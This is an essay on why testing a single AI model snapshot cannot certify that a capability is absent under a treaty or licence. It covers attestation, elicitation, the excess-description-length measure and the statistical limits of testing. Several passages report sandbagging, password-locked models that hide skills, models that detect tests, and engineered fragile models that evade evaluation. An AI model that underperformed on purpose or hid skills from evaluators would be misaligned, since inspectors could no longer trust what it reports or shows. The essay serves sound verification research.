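# Why testing one version of an AI model cannot certify that a capability is absent when cheap fine-tuning could add it

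## What a capability clause forbids and what an inspector can test

A capability clause is a rule that forbids or limits a skill of AI models, rather than the computing power used to build them or the ways people use them. It could appear in a law, a licence or a treaty between states. An inspector can test a model and record its score, but the owner can keep changing the model file after the inspector has left, often at small cost.

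Suppose a treaty forbids its parties to possess any model that scores above 50% on test T, which measures a worrying skill such as breaking into computer networks. One party declares its model, and inspectors find that it scores 12%. Read literally, the clause bans a file that scores above 50%, so the declared file complies. But the other parties presumably wanted assurance that this party doesn't have the skill and won't have it next week, and the score is much less direct evidence of that.

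### Weights and the ways of changing them

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. During training, a program runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. For a leading model, the main round of training, which developers call pre-training, takes thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the size of this training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform.

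Changing a finished model usually takes far less than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, with little or no training. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the output of another, which transfers skill without copying the weights. All three produce a derivative, a new model made from an old one. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. It can raise a score on T without changing the weights.

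The 12% therefore applies only to the fixed set of weights that the party declared, as the inspectors tested it on a given date and in a given configuration.

A low score can also have different causes. Developers train most commercial models to decline certain requests, and a model that declines every question on T scores zero even if it could answer them correctly. Another model may attempt every question and get nearly all of them wrong. The refusing model may already have the skill, and removing the refusals could be enough to expose it, while the failing model would still need much more training. Inspectors can partly separate the two cases by counting refusals and wrong answers separately, but a developer can also train a model to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly.

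### Why write a rule about skills at all

Most existing rules are based on computing power instead of capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting at 10²⁶. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals that also use computing power. Four give numbers, and their outright bans start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

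Compute is an attractive target for verification because inspectors can find and count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that frontier training needs large clusters of physical chips, and that one company makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The board adds that many properties of the models themselves are hard to verify, even for the people who built them.

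Compute, however, is only a proxy for what a model can do, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) documents disagreement among researchers about how good a proxy it is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on compute for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. They say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. That objection applies to a rule about permission to train, but not to a rule about possession like the one in the imaginary treaty, which applies once there is a model to test.

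Their draft also shows what a compute rule can miss. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of older models that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² need approval, and smaller ones need none. The drafters estimate that sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in roughly a week. They consider this safe because models trained from scratch with so little compute have so far looked innocuous. But fine-tuning starts from everything a model has already learned. Using 10²² FLOP to fine-tune a model like DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10²⁴ to train, adds only a third of one percent to the total. The drafters think it is feasible to stop large modifications of models already in circulation, but their rule deliberately leaves small ones below the limit.

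The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more compute while it answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to the compute a model uses while answering. This makes a rule that names the skill directly appealing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already define capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, although crossing one triggers stronger security and deployment controls rather than a ban.

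### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Under the imaginary clause, an inspector can try to establish whether the model on the test machine is the declared model, how it scored, and whether the party lacks the capability. The first is the easiest to establish, because the inspector only has to compare two strings of characters.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. So an inspector can record the hash of the weights that scored 12%, then a month later ask for the hash of the weights running in the party's data centre and compare the two.

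A party that wanted to cheat could program its server to report the expected hash while running something else. Secure processors, or enclaves, are meant to prevent this, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it hashes every layer of software it loads. It signs these hashes together with a random number that the inspector has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The inspector compares the hashes with those of software whose source code is open to inspection. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes the last step, in which the server program hashes the weights it has loaded. The inspector can trust this hash because the program that computed it has already been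 verified.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version that also covers the score. Their enclave runs the test on the weights and signs a statement linking the hash of the model, the hashes of the test code and questions, and the result. The statement goes into a public log. When the provider later loads a model to serve users, another enclave hashes it, compares the hash with the one in the log, and aborts if they differ. Inspectors with such a system would know that the model answering in the data centre has exactly the same weights as the one that scored 12%.

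The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors at under 2 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without the enclave. Secure modes on AI chips have since removed most of that slowdown. Trask and colleagues tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on another organisation's secret questions inside an enclave with an H100 chip, which they describe as the first test of its kind. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that well-configured models ran only about 1–3% slower in secure mode, on setups of up to eight chips. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

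A hash also identifies only the exact data it was computed from. Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights untouched and stores the changes in a small add-on file called an adapter. An inspector who hashed only the base model would miss it, so the digest in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers both. Compression causes the opposite problem. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit the enclave, which changes every hash, so the enclave issues a separate statement that the compressed file came from the original. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% in a somewhat different set-up. A gap that size could decide whether a model falls above or below a legal limit, such as 50%.

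The hardware probably doesn't deserve this much trust yet. AMD acknowledges in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that researchers with physical access to a server broke the confidentiality of data in its enclaves. AMD plans no mitigation, because it regards physical attacks as out of scope. Intel (2025) takes the same position, and the Google pilot ran on Intel's technology. An attacker who uses such a breach to obtain a chip's signing secrets can forge any report, including the hashes in it. A company that wants to keep customers' data from a cloud provider's staff may be able to accept the exclusion of physical attacks, but under a treaty the suspected cheat has physical access because it owns the building and the servers. The UN board likewise expects that some states will be able to break the confidentiality of such systems.

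The inspector also has to trust the chip manufacturers, and AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. In the pilot, Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report, and some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and closed to inspection, which the evaluators knew and accepted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid relying on any such chip by having a gateway device record a cluster's network traffic for later checking, but the design is still schematic.

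Even perfect hardware would cover only the machines the inspector gets to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that tests of known models do not reveal a party's secret deployments. Unless somebody keeps the declared weights in custody, a hash also does not prevent anyone from copying them and fine-tuning the copy elsewhere. The fine-tuned copy would have a new hash, but the inspector would have no occasion to compute it.

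### Authentic tests and effective tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the most direct treatment of this problem, written with the United States and China in mind as the parties. Scher and Thiergart require an evaluation to be authentic, meaning that the evaluators test the model of interest and no other; secure, meaning that neither the weights nor the test questions leak; and effective, meaning that it measures the property it is supposed to measure.

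They are fairly optimistic about authenticity and security. They call the methods "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations" and treat what remains as narrow engineering problems, though they caution that existing AI chips have not had enough real-world testing to be trusted against a determined state. They estimate that the hash-matching technique will take one to four years to mature. If the hardware falls short, inspectors could watch the tests in person, or both sides could run them in a data centre they both trust.

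They regard effectiveness as a long-term scientific project. The central difficulty is elicitation, which means bringing out a skill that a model already has through prompting, tools or light training. Evaluators may lack the time or access to do it well. Somebody may discover a better technique after the inspection. The developer may have trained the model to underperform, or the model may underperform of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging. In any of these cases, the 12% result would be authentic but would understate the model's ability.

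A capability clause makes the problem worse than in ordinary testing because it reverses the developer's incentive. Developers normally want high scores, so the usual worry about leaked test questions is that they inflate results, but a party to the imaginary treaty wants a low score on T. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a reason to keep the questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to fail on them. Secrecy helps only partly, because a developer who knows the subject of T can train the model to fail on the whole subject. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

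Scher and Thiergart list a remedy called "proof of sufficient capability elicitation", a demonstration that the test would be reliable even if the developer or the model were holding back. They estimate that it would take one to five years of research, but add that it "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems." This is a guess about future systems, and they give no argument for it, so it is weak evidence on its own. It deserves some weight because they are otherwise hopeful about verification. Their doubt concerns only skills that are already in the weights. Even flawless elicitation would not show how far the party could raise the score above 12% by further training.

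Measuring either properly may require inspectors to do more than ask the model questions. Scher and Thiergart expect that effective evaluations could involve fine-tuning the model or examining its internals. Such tests are poorly suited to a sealed enclave, where both sides must approve the code in advance and agree on what the evaluators may learn from it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using the lower-tech arrangement for them, in which inspectors work inside a tightly secured data centre that both sides trust.

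## Demonstrated, latent and reachable capability

The snapshot, M, is the declared set of weights. Its score on test T, written S(M), is the model's demonstrated capability, and was 12% in the imaginary treaty. The score depends on the configuration, which includes the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts.

The configuration can matter a lot. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared AI agents given the same budget of 10,000 data labels, changing only the prompt and the scaffolding. In one set-up, blocking agents from submitting early made them use nearly all their labels but did little to improve their scores. The best scores came from set-ups that reduced the text an agent had to keep in context as it worked.

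Latent capability is skill that the weights already encode but the test did not bring out. A model that declines every question on T may have a lot of it.

Reachable capability is the best score that anyone could get by changing the snapshot within a stated budget B:

R(M,B) = the highest S(M′) over every M′ that someone can make from M at a cost of at most B

The changes include fine-tuning, merging and added tools. Leaving the model alone is also allowed and costs nothing, so R is never below S. The gap between them is the headroom:

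H(B) = R(M,B) − S(M)

Suppose a week of fine-tuning for $10,000 could raise the declared model to 55%, and nothing else at that price does better. Its headroom at that budget is then 43 percentage points. The party complies with the treaty today but could produce a model the treaty forbids in one week for $10,000.

Reachable capability, R, is the highest score anyone could get the model to reach by any method, including methods nobody has invented yet. An experiment that reaches 55% therefore proves that R is at least 55%, but a failed experiment proves very little about R.

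### Why the budget needs stating, and in several parts

If the budget B has no limit, the reachable capabilities R no longer depend on the snapshot M. A party with the chips and data to train a leading model from scratch can overwrite every weight in the snapshot, so a file of random numbers has the same R as an expertly trained model of the same size and design. A clause against any model that "could acquire" the skill would therefore forbid every model of that size and design. If B is zero, R equals S, and the clause covers only what the inspectors saw.

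The idea that a model lacks a skill has the same problem. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a great many word sequences. They therefore define a model's accessible support as what it can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some appear only if someone samples enough answers, and some require a series of unlikely steps.

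If a model solves a problem on average once in a thousand attempts, a test with one attempt will almost always record a failure. Someone who can make a thousand attempts and recognise a correct answer will succeed about 63% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accounts for this in its definitions, which sort tasks by the model's chance of solving them, with one cut-off for practical impossibility and a higher one for reliable success.

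B also has several components: money, computing power, data, expertise and time. These don't convert freely into one another, so a single dollar figure would leave out too much. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studied fine-tuning language models into classifiers on a fixed budget for labelling data. Depending on the situation, the best use of the money was many cheap labels, a few good ones, or a mixture. Adding some worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same labelling cost, but knowing to do that takes expertise, which the labelling cost doesn't include.

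The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits only computing power and requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. A party with ten thousand expert-written examples and a party with none could both train below that threshold without approval, but would probably end up with very different models.

Some budgets also cannot be ranked against each other. A million dollars and one day may produce more or less capability than ten thousand dollars and a year, depending on the skill. R is certain not to fall only if no component of the budget shrinks. A usable clause would therefore list each component, for example $50,000, 10²¹ FLOP, 5,000 training examples, three engineers and one month. It would also need to state which other models the party may use, since merging and distillation add skill from models outside the snapshot.

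### Telling elicitation from teaching

Two models can get the same failing score on T and still need very different amounts of training to pass it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this difference with excess description length (EDL), which is the amount of useful information a model takes from its training examples.

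If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss on that example is −log₂ p bits. A model that guesses blindly among four options gives each a probability of 25% and has a loss of 2 bits. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 87% has a loss of 0.2 bits.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure through two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. She sends him the answers one at a time, compressed using the model's current predictions, so an answer takes few bits if the model gives it high probability and many if it doesn't. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The total length of Alice's message is the sum of the model's losses on the answers, each measured just before the model is trained on that answer.

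Some of that message would be necessary even with the finished model, which still makes errors. EDL subtracts this remainder:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L), summed over the n training examples

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on fresh test examples.

Suppose two models both start at 2 bits of loss per example and end at 0.2 after 100 examples. The quick model stays at 2 bits for the first five examples and then drops immediately to 0.2. The slow model's loss falls linearly over all 100 examples.

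| | Quick model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to send the 100 answers | 29 | about 110 |
| Bits the finished model would need for 100 new answers | 20 | 20 |
| EDL | 9 | about 90 |
| EDL per example, if training stops after 10 | 0.9 | about 0.1 |
| EDL per example after 100 | 0.09 | about 0.9 |

The quick model has an excess loss of 1.8 bits on each of five examples, a total of 9 bits. The slow model has an average excess loss of about 0.9 bits over a hundred examples, a total of about 90 bits. Anyone who compared only their scores before and after training would see no difference between them.

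The quick model learns everything at the start, so the information it absorbs per example falls as the same 9 bits cover more examples. The slow model keeps absorbing new information, and its per-example figure rises. Donoway and colleagues use this difference to distinguish elicitation, where the figure falls steadily, from teaching, where it can rise for a while.

They illustrate the rise with a toy model in which a skill consists of separate concepts and each training example covers one of them at random. Information per example climbs until the model has seen about 1.8 examples per concept, then falls as the examples start to repeat. For a skill with 50 concepts, the peak comes near the 90th example.

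Elicitation can take so little data because the model may only lack information about which of its abilities to apply. For example, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?". One worked example shows which kind of answer the user wants, and that improves every later answer too. If eight ways of responding are equally likely, a single well-chosen example can remove all 3 bits of uncertainty.

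### What the measure depends on

EDL depends above all on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues show this by running the same simple procedure at two learning rates, one a tenth of the other. Loss stays high for longer in the slower run, so its EDL is different even if both runs finish in the same place. They regard this dependence as a real property of learning, since some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison.

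An inspector has to be more careful, because a party that chose the training procedure could pick one that trains the model slowly, making a latent skill look like one that takes a lot of teaching. The inspector would want to try several good procedures and use the lowest EDL at which any of them reaches the target score.

The choice of examples also matters. A model that has to learn to write "The answer is X" absorbs information about the format before any about the subject, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Averaging can also hide gains in rare skills. If 1% of the test questions concern the worrying part of a subject and training cuts the loss on those by 2 bits each, this lowers the average loss by only 0.02 bits per question. A narrow skill can therefore change a lot even when EDL over a broad test is low.

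EDL measures information from the training data, not the cost of computing power, so it is relevant mainly to the data component of B. A capability could take few bits to bring out and still require a skilled engineer and weeks of failed attempts.

The larger gap is that the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, where the developer gives the model correct answers to imitate. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, where the model tries its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. According to Li and Liu, when such training penalizes straying from the original model, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

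This formula can produce sudden jumps. In the earlier example of an answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts, the probability rises to 9% if the answer's reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 4.6β, to 50% at 6.9β, and to 91% at 9.2β. A test score could therefore rise from nearly zero to nearly perfect even though training only reweighted what the model could already produce. An answer with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, and Li and Liu use that limit to separate eliciting a skill from creating one.

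Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually sharpens skills a model already has or adds new ones. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus that it sharpens existing skills. But the paper also reports a training recipe whose models solved more problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, a mathematics competition, even when the comparison allowed many attempts per problem. That counts as evidence of new skills, yet the paper also describes the gain as eliciting a latent ability, and results on the 2024 problems differed for reasons it leaves open. It would be unwise for a treaty to depend on this distinction when one paper can reasonably describe the same result both ways.

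### How small a change can be enough

EDL came with toy models rather than experiments, but the earlier *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) studied the question experimentally by limiting how many of a model's parameters (its individual weights) could change during fine-tuning. It measured how much of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one could be closed by training only a few randomly chosen parameters.

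Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with eight billion parameters, ten thousand is one in 800,000. A logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model families and sizes, and for reasoning models.

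Even with only a hundred parameters to adjust, finding the right values requires running the whole model on training data many times. The 95% is also relative to what full fine-tuning achieved in the experiment, which may fall short of R.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds similarly small sizes using a different measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it has access to the model. This measure doesn't depend on one training algorithm. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pre-trained models to mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. Checkpoints saved during pre-training often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach strong performance, while after post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant), a program of less than a kilobyte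 could be enough.

A weakness of the measure is that nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program. Although a short program proves that the skill was easy to reach, a better search might find one after an earlier search has failed.

Neither result alone proves that the model already had the skill. It helps to change what a model knows and see whether the amount of training it needs also changes. Donoway and colleagues report such an experiment in outline. First teaching a model multiplication in operator notation turned a task that had required teaching into one that required only elicitation, and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Randomly shuffling the training labels brought EDL close to zero, as expected, because that left no pattern to learn.

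*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance, sometimes a few bits from a single example. This is decent evidence that the distinction between elicitation and teaching is real. The models that Donoway and colleagues list in their preview had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, and the tasks were ordinary benchmarks. Applying the exact ratios to network intrusion or biology would be a guess.

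### Five models that fail the same test

**A model that refuses** has the skill but declines to use it, so S is low and R is high at a very small budget. Whether the skill counts as latent depends on the definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model scores clearly above a baseline across many questions and prompts, even after small changes in wording. It reserves "latent" for skills that prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) can bring out, and calls a skill absent if it requires explicit training. By that standard, a model that stops refusing only after light fine-tuning would lack the skill. That seems wrong for arms control, because the knowledge is already in the weights. EDL handles this case better, since a few bits of training would be enough to bring the skill out.

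When a developer has suppressed a model's skill after training, there may be no refusals to count. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tried to recover hidden skills from password-locked models and from a more resistant type they designed. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the skill in the more resistant models.

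The skill is latent in both varieties, but an inspector who relied on prompts would have missed it in one of them. The effort needed to reach the skill also depends on who is trying. An inspector may need data, chips and days of work, while the developer only has to type the password. A clause that sets B according to how hard the skill is for the inspector to reach would therefore understate what the developer can do. If the developer instead tried to erase the skill, the question is how much of it survives.

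**A developer may keep a subject out of a model's training data.** The weights then contain no facts about it to elicit, so S is low and an inspector should expect the teaching signature, with information per example rising at first. But the model can still read, calculate and write code, which reduces what remains to be taught. The multiplication experiment gives some idea of how much teaching a prerequisite can save. So even when two models both lack a skill, one may need much less training to acquire it.

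Now someone puts a textbook on the subject into the same model's prompt. The weights and their hash stay the same, but the score may rise a lot. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines a model's natural capability as its performance without help, and its intrinsic capability as its performance when someone supplies the correct prerequisites. The model in this example could have low natural capability and high intrinsic capability.

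It is hard to say whether the book elicited a skill or created one, because the facts came from the book but the ability to apply them was already in the weights. Li and Liu would lean towards creation, because they count new information among the things that can expand what a model can reach. EDL has nothing to measure because no training took place. R doesn't depend on the answer, since the book costs perhaps a hundred dollars and any gain it brings is headroom at that price. The treaty still has to settle whether T is an open-book test, because that decides whether the gain belongs to S or to H.

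**An untrained network** has random weights, scores at chance and contains nothing useful to elicit. Its R stays close to chance on any demanding test when the budget is small, but matches that of any other network of the same design when the budget covers a full pre-training run.

*Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks* (2018) provides a useful control for studies that count trained parameters. It trained part of an image network and left the rest at its random starting values. With 0.83 million of its 6.1 million parameters trained, the network picked the right category out of 200 for about 22% of images, compared with 36% when all of them were trained and 0.5% for guessing. The skill was new, and training a modest share of the weights was enough to produce much of it. A low count of trained parameters therefore doesn't prove that a skill was latent unless training the same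 number in an untrained network fails to produce it.

The number of adjustable dimensions needed also varies with the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found that sorting images into 100 categories took more dimensions than sorting them into 10, in networks of nearly identical size. The paper also tested one small language model but warns against extending that result to large ones.

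### Should a clause treat latent and teachable skills alike?

There is a good case for treating latent skills more strictly than skills a model lacks. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent skill, while teaching a model a new skill means overcoming an information barrier that is higher and easier to predict. Someone who steals a model may need only a handful of examples to elicit a latent skill, but if the model never saw the subject, they have to find or write the training material, which takes knowledge and leaves traces.

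The objection to this classification is that it only roughly indicates what the other parties to the treaty want to know, which is how soon and how cheaply this party could have a forbidden model. Teaching a model a missing skill from the textbook may cost less than breaking a strong suppression, even though the suppressed skill is the latent one. A state with a national laboratory can probably afford either.

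A rule that covered only latent skills would also be easy to exploit. A party could teach its model every prerequisite of the forbidden skill and stop before the last step. Each prerequisite might be harmless and legal, and the weights would still not contain the skill itself. But if the multiplication result carries over to other subjects, teaching the skill could then take a tenth to a hundredth as much information as it would have at the start. A rule that covered every teachable skill would forbid all models, because any skill can be taught with a large enough budget.

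A limit on R(M,B) avoids both problems. The clause would forbid any snapshot that someone could raise above 50% on T within the stated budget, by any method. A point gained by eliciting an existing ability would count the same as a point gained by teaching a new one. The parties would still argue about how large B should be, but that argument would at least be about costs.

The distinction still matters for choosing B and deciding what else to control. If a skill is latent, restricting access to training data on the subject achieves almost nothing, because a few examples are enough to elicit it and almost anyone with some knowledge of the subject can write them. If the model must be taught the skill, data and expertise may be scarce, and controlling them could keep R low. Deliberate suppression probably deserves its own provision, since a party that hides a skill behind a password has deceived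 the inspectors regardless of the budget.

The right budget B also depends on who will hold the weights. Under a treaty between states, B should reflect what a government could spend, and at that level many teachable skills are about as easy to reach as latent ones. A regulator licensing the open release of a model's weights has to consider everyone who might download them. Most of them can manage a few examples and an afternoon of fine-tuning, but very few can put together a course of training in a specialised subject, so latent skills are a much more urgent problem than teachable ones.

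## The argument against certifying absence, premise by premise

An inspector who certifies that the party in the imaginary treaty lacks the skill is claiming much more than that one file scored 12%. The argument against issuing such a certificate has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The clause forbids having a skill, not owning a file that scores low.
2. A test result holds for the configuration that the inspectors tested.
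3. For some skills, a modification within a small budget takes the model over the line.
4. The party can make that modification after the inspection, where nobody sees it.
5. So a passing score does not certify that the party lacks the skill.

Earlier work on company safety tests makes parts of this argument. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) advised developers to treat the measured level of any dangerous capability as a lower bound, since later enhancements might raise it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capabilities.

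### Writing the clause about the file

The easiest fix is to change the clause to forbid possession of any file that scores above 50% on T, without mentioning skills. The inspectors would then be measuring exactly what the treaty forbids. Many good rules work this way. A speed limit, for example, applies to how fast a car is going, and nobody has to prove that the car couldn't go faster.

A clause about files is useful when, for example, an informant turns up with a file that scores 55%, which clearly violates it. But speed limits work because the police can measure speed on the road at any time. Under the file clause, a party can keep a file that scores 12% next to a folder of training data, then spend a week and $10,000 fine-tuning it into a forbidden file with no inspector there to test it.

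The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids a finished product, the weapon, and lets states produce nuclear material for peaceful purposes. It would be much less effective if inspectors didn't also visit the plants that produce this material. A clause about files would similarly need someone to monitor the steps between a legal file and an illegal one.

The word "having" can also be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a party whose only model scores 12% doesn't have the skill on the day of the inspection, and a certificate for that day could be true. The argument needs a looser reading, on which a party has a skill if it could get it at a small stated cost. Anyone who rejects the looser reading can accept the other premises and still sign the certificate, but it would be valid only until the inspection ended.

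### What 300 failures establish

If inspectors give a model weaker than the one in the treaty 300 independent trials, with tasks drawn at random from T, and it fails all of them, they can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 1%. A model with a 1% success rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of failing every trial. After n straight failures, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

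A rate below 1% can still matter to someone who can make many attempts and recognise a success. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time would fail all 300 trials in about 22% of inspections. The trials also have to be independent. If the same badly written prompt caused all 300 failures, they provide little more evidence than a single failure would.

The bound applies only to that model under those conditions. None of the trials involved a fine-tuned copy, so even three million of them would measure S very precisely but leave R unknown.

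Testing has limits even for a model that nobody changes. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, edited small networks to remove a skill, then checked the result with a solver, a program that proves statements about every input in a region instead of sampling some. One edited network passed tests at 40,401 evenly spaced points and 300 random ones, but the solver found an input, inside a band 0.0006 wide, where the skill was intact.

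Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic black-box test, in which the tester sees only the model's outputs, can certify that a capability has been removed. Any such test leaves gaps between the inputs it checks, and there is always some network that behaves perfectly on the checked inputs but still has the capability on inputs in a gap. The proof doesn't cover tests that choose inputs at random or analyse the model's weights.

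Picking test inputs at random limits how big the gap can be, as in the 1% bound above, but a tiny gap can remain. A search through ordinarily trained networks found a few with surviving regions smaller than 1.5 millionths of the input space. A random tester would need at least two million trials for a 95% chance of hitting a region that small. These were toy networks with four or five inputs, so the numbers don't transfer to language models.

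*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited black-box access to a model is not enough to certify how it will behave after a single training update. Two models can give the same output for every input and still have different weights, so the same update can change their behavior in different ways.

Their theorem covers forbidden outputs, such as harmful answers, not skill scores, but one of their experiments comes close to a capability clause. They built language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that output none of a set of invented facts when questioned. After one training step on harmless, unrelated examples, the models output all of them. The effect depended on the choice of examples, as a step on mathematics problems recovered none of the facts.

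Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose and don't claim that ordinary training produces anything like them. That should reassure a company testing a model it trained in good faith. It is less reassuring under a treaty, because a party that wants to cheat can build such a model deliberately.

### Do low scorers stay low?

The proofs are about worst cases, and an inspector could fairly object that most models aren't worst cases. Perhaps a model that does badly on a subject before fine-tuning usually does badly afterwards too. The 12% would then be a decent guide to R, though not a guarantee.

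In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested a similar question. They made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in their pre-training, and fine-tuned each one on three kinds of task. They then compared the models in pairs and checked how often a measurement taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which model would do better afterward. There were 1,225 pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right on average.

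| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Answering with retrieved documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how well the model predicts ordinary text) | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Score on the same kind of task, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 57% | 77% | 47% |

Perplexity did worse than chance. The task score, the closest thing here to an inspector's test, was quite informative for one kind of task and nearly useless for the other two. A classifier that combined five measurements still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

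This comparison made the inspector's task somewhat harder. All 50 models were the same size, and many pairs ended up with similar scores, so it was difficult to predict which would do better. Zeng and colleagues point out that perplexity does track fine-tuned performance when models differ in size. A very small model that scores far below a leading one will probably still be behind after both get the same fine-tuning.

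But the treaty has a fixed line, and a model's rank doesn't show whether it can cross that line. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of the same model, saved at different points in training, that both scored 3.5% on invented arithmetic problems. They trained both with the same reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. An inspector with only the first scores would have written the same report about both, even though one needed just one more round of training to cross a 50% line.

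A model may score low partly because it is unfamiliar with the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how two mathematics tests ranked the same models. The rankings disagreed when the models took the tests without preparation and agreed much better after every model had some training on the task, even though that training used no separate set of worked solutions.

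Scaffolding can make an even bigger difference. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of software flaw. At first it succeeded in 5% of cases. With new scaffolding, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but the skill tested is close to the one that T measures.

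So low scorers stay low often enough for the score to be worth something, and not often enough to rely on it alone.

### Crossing the line on a small budget

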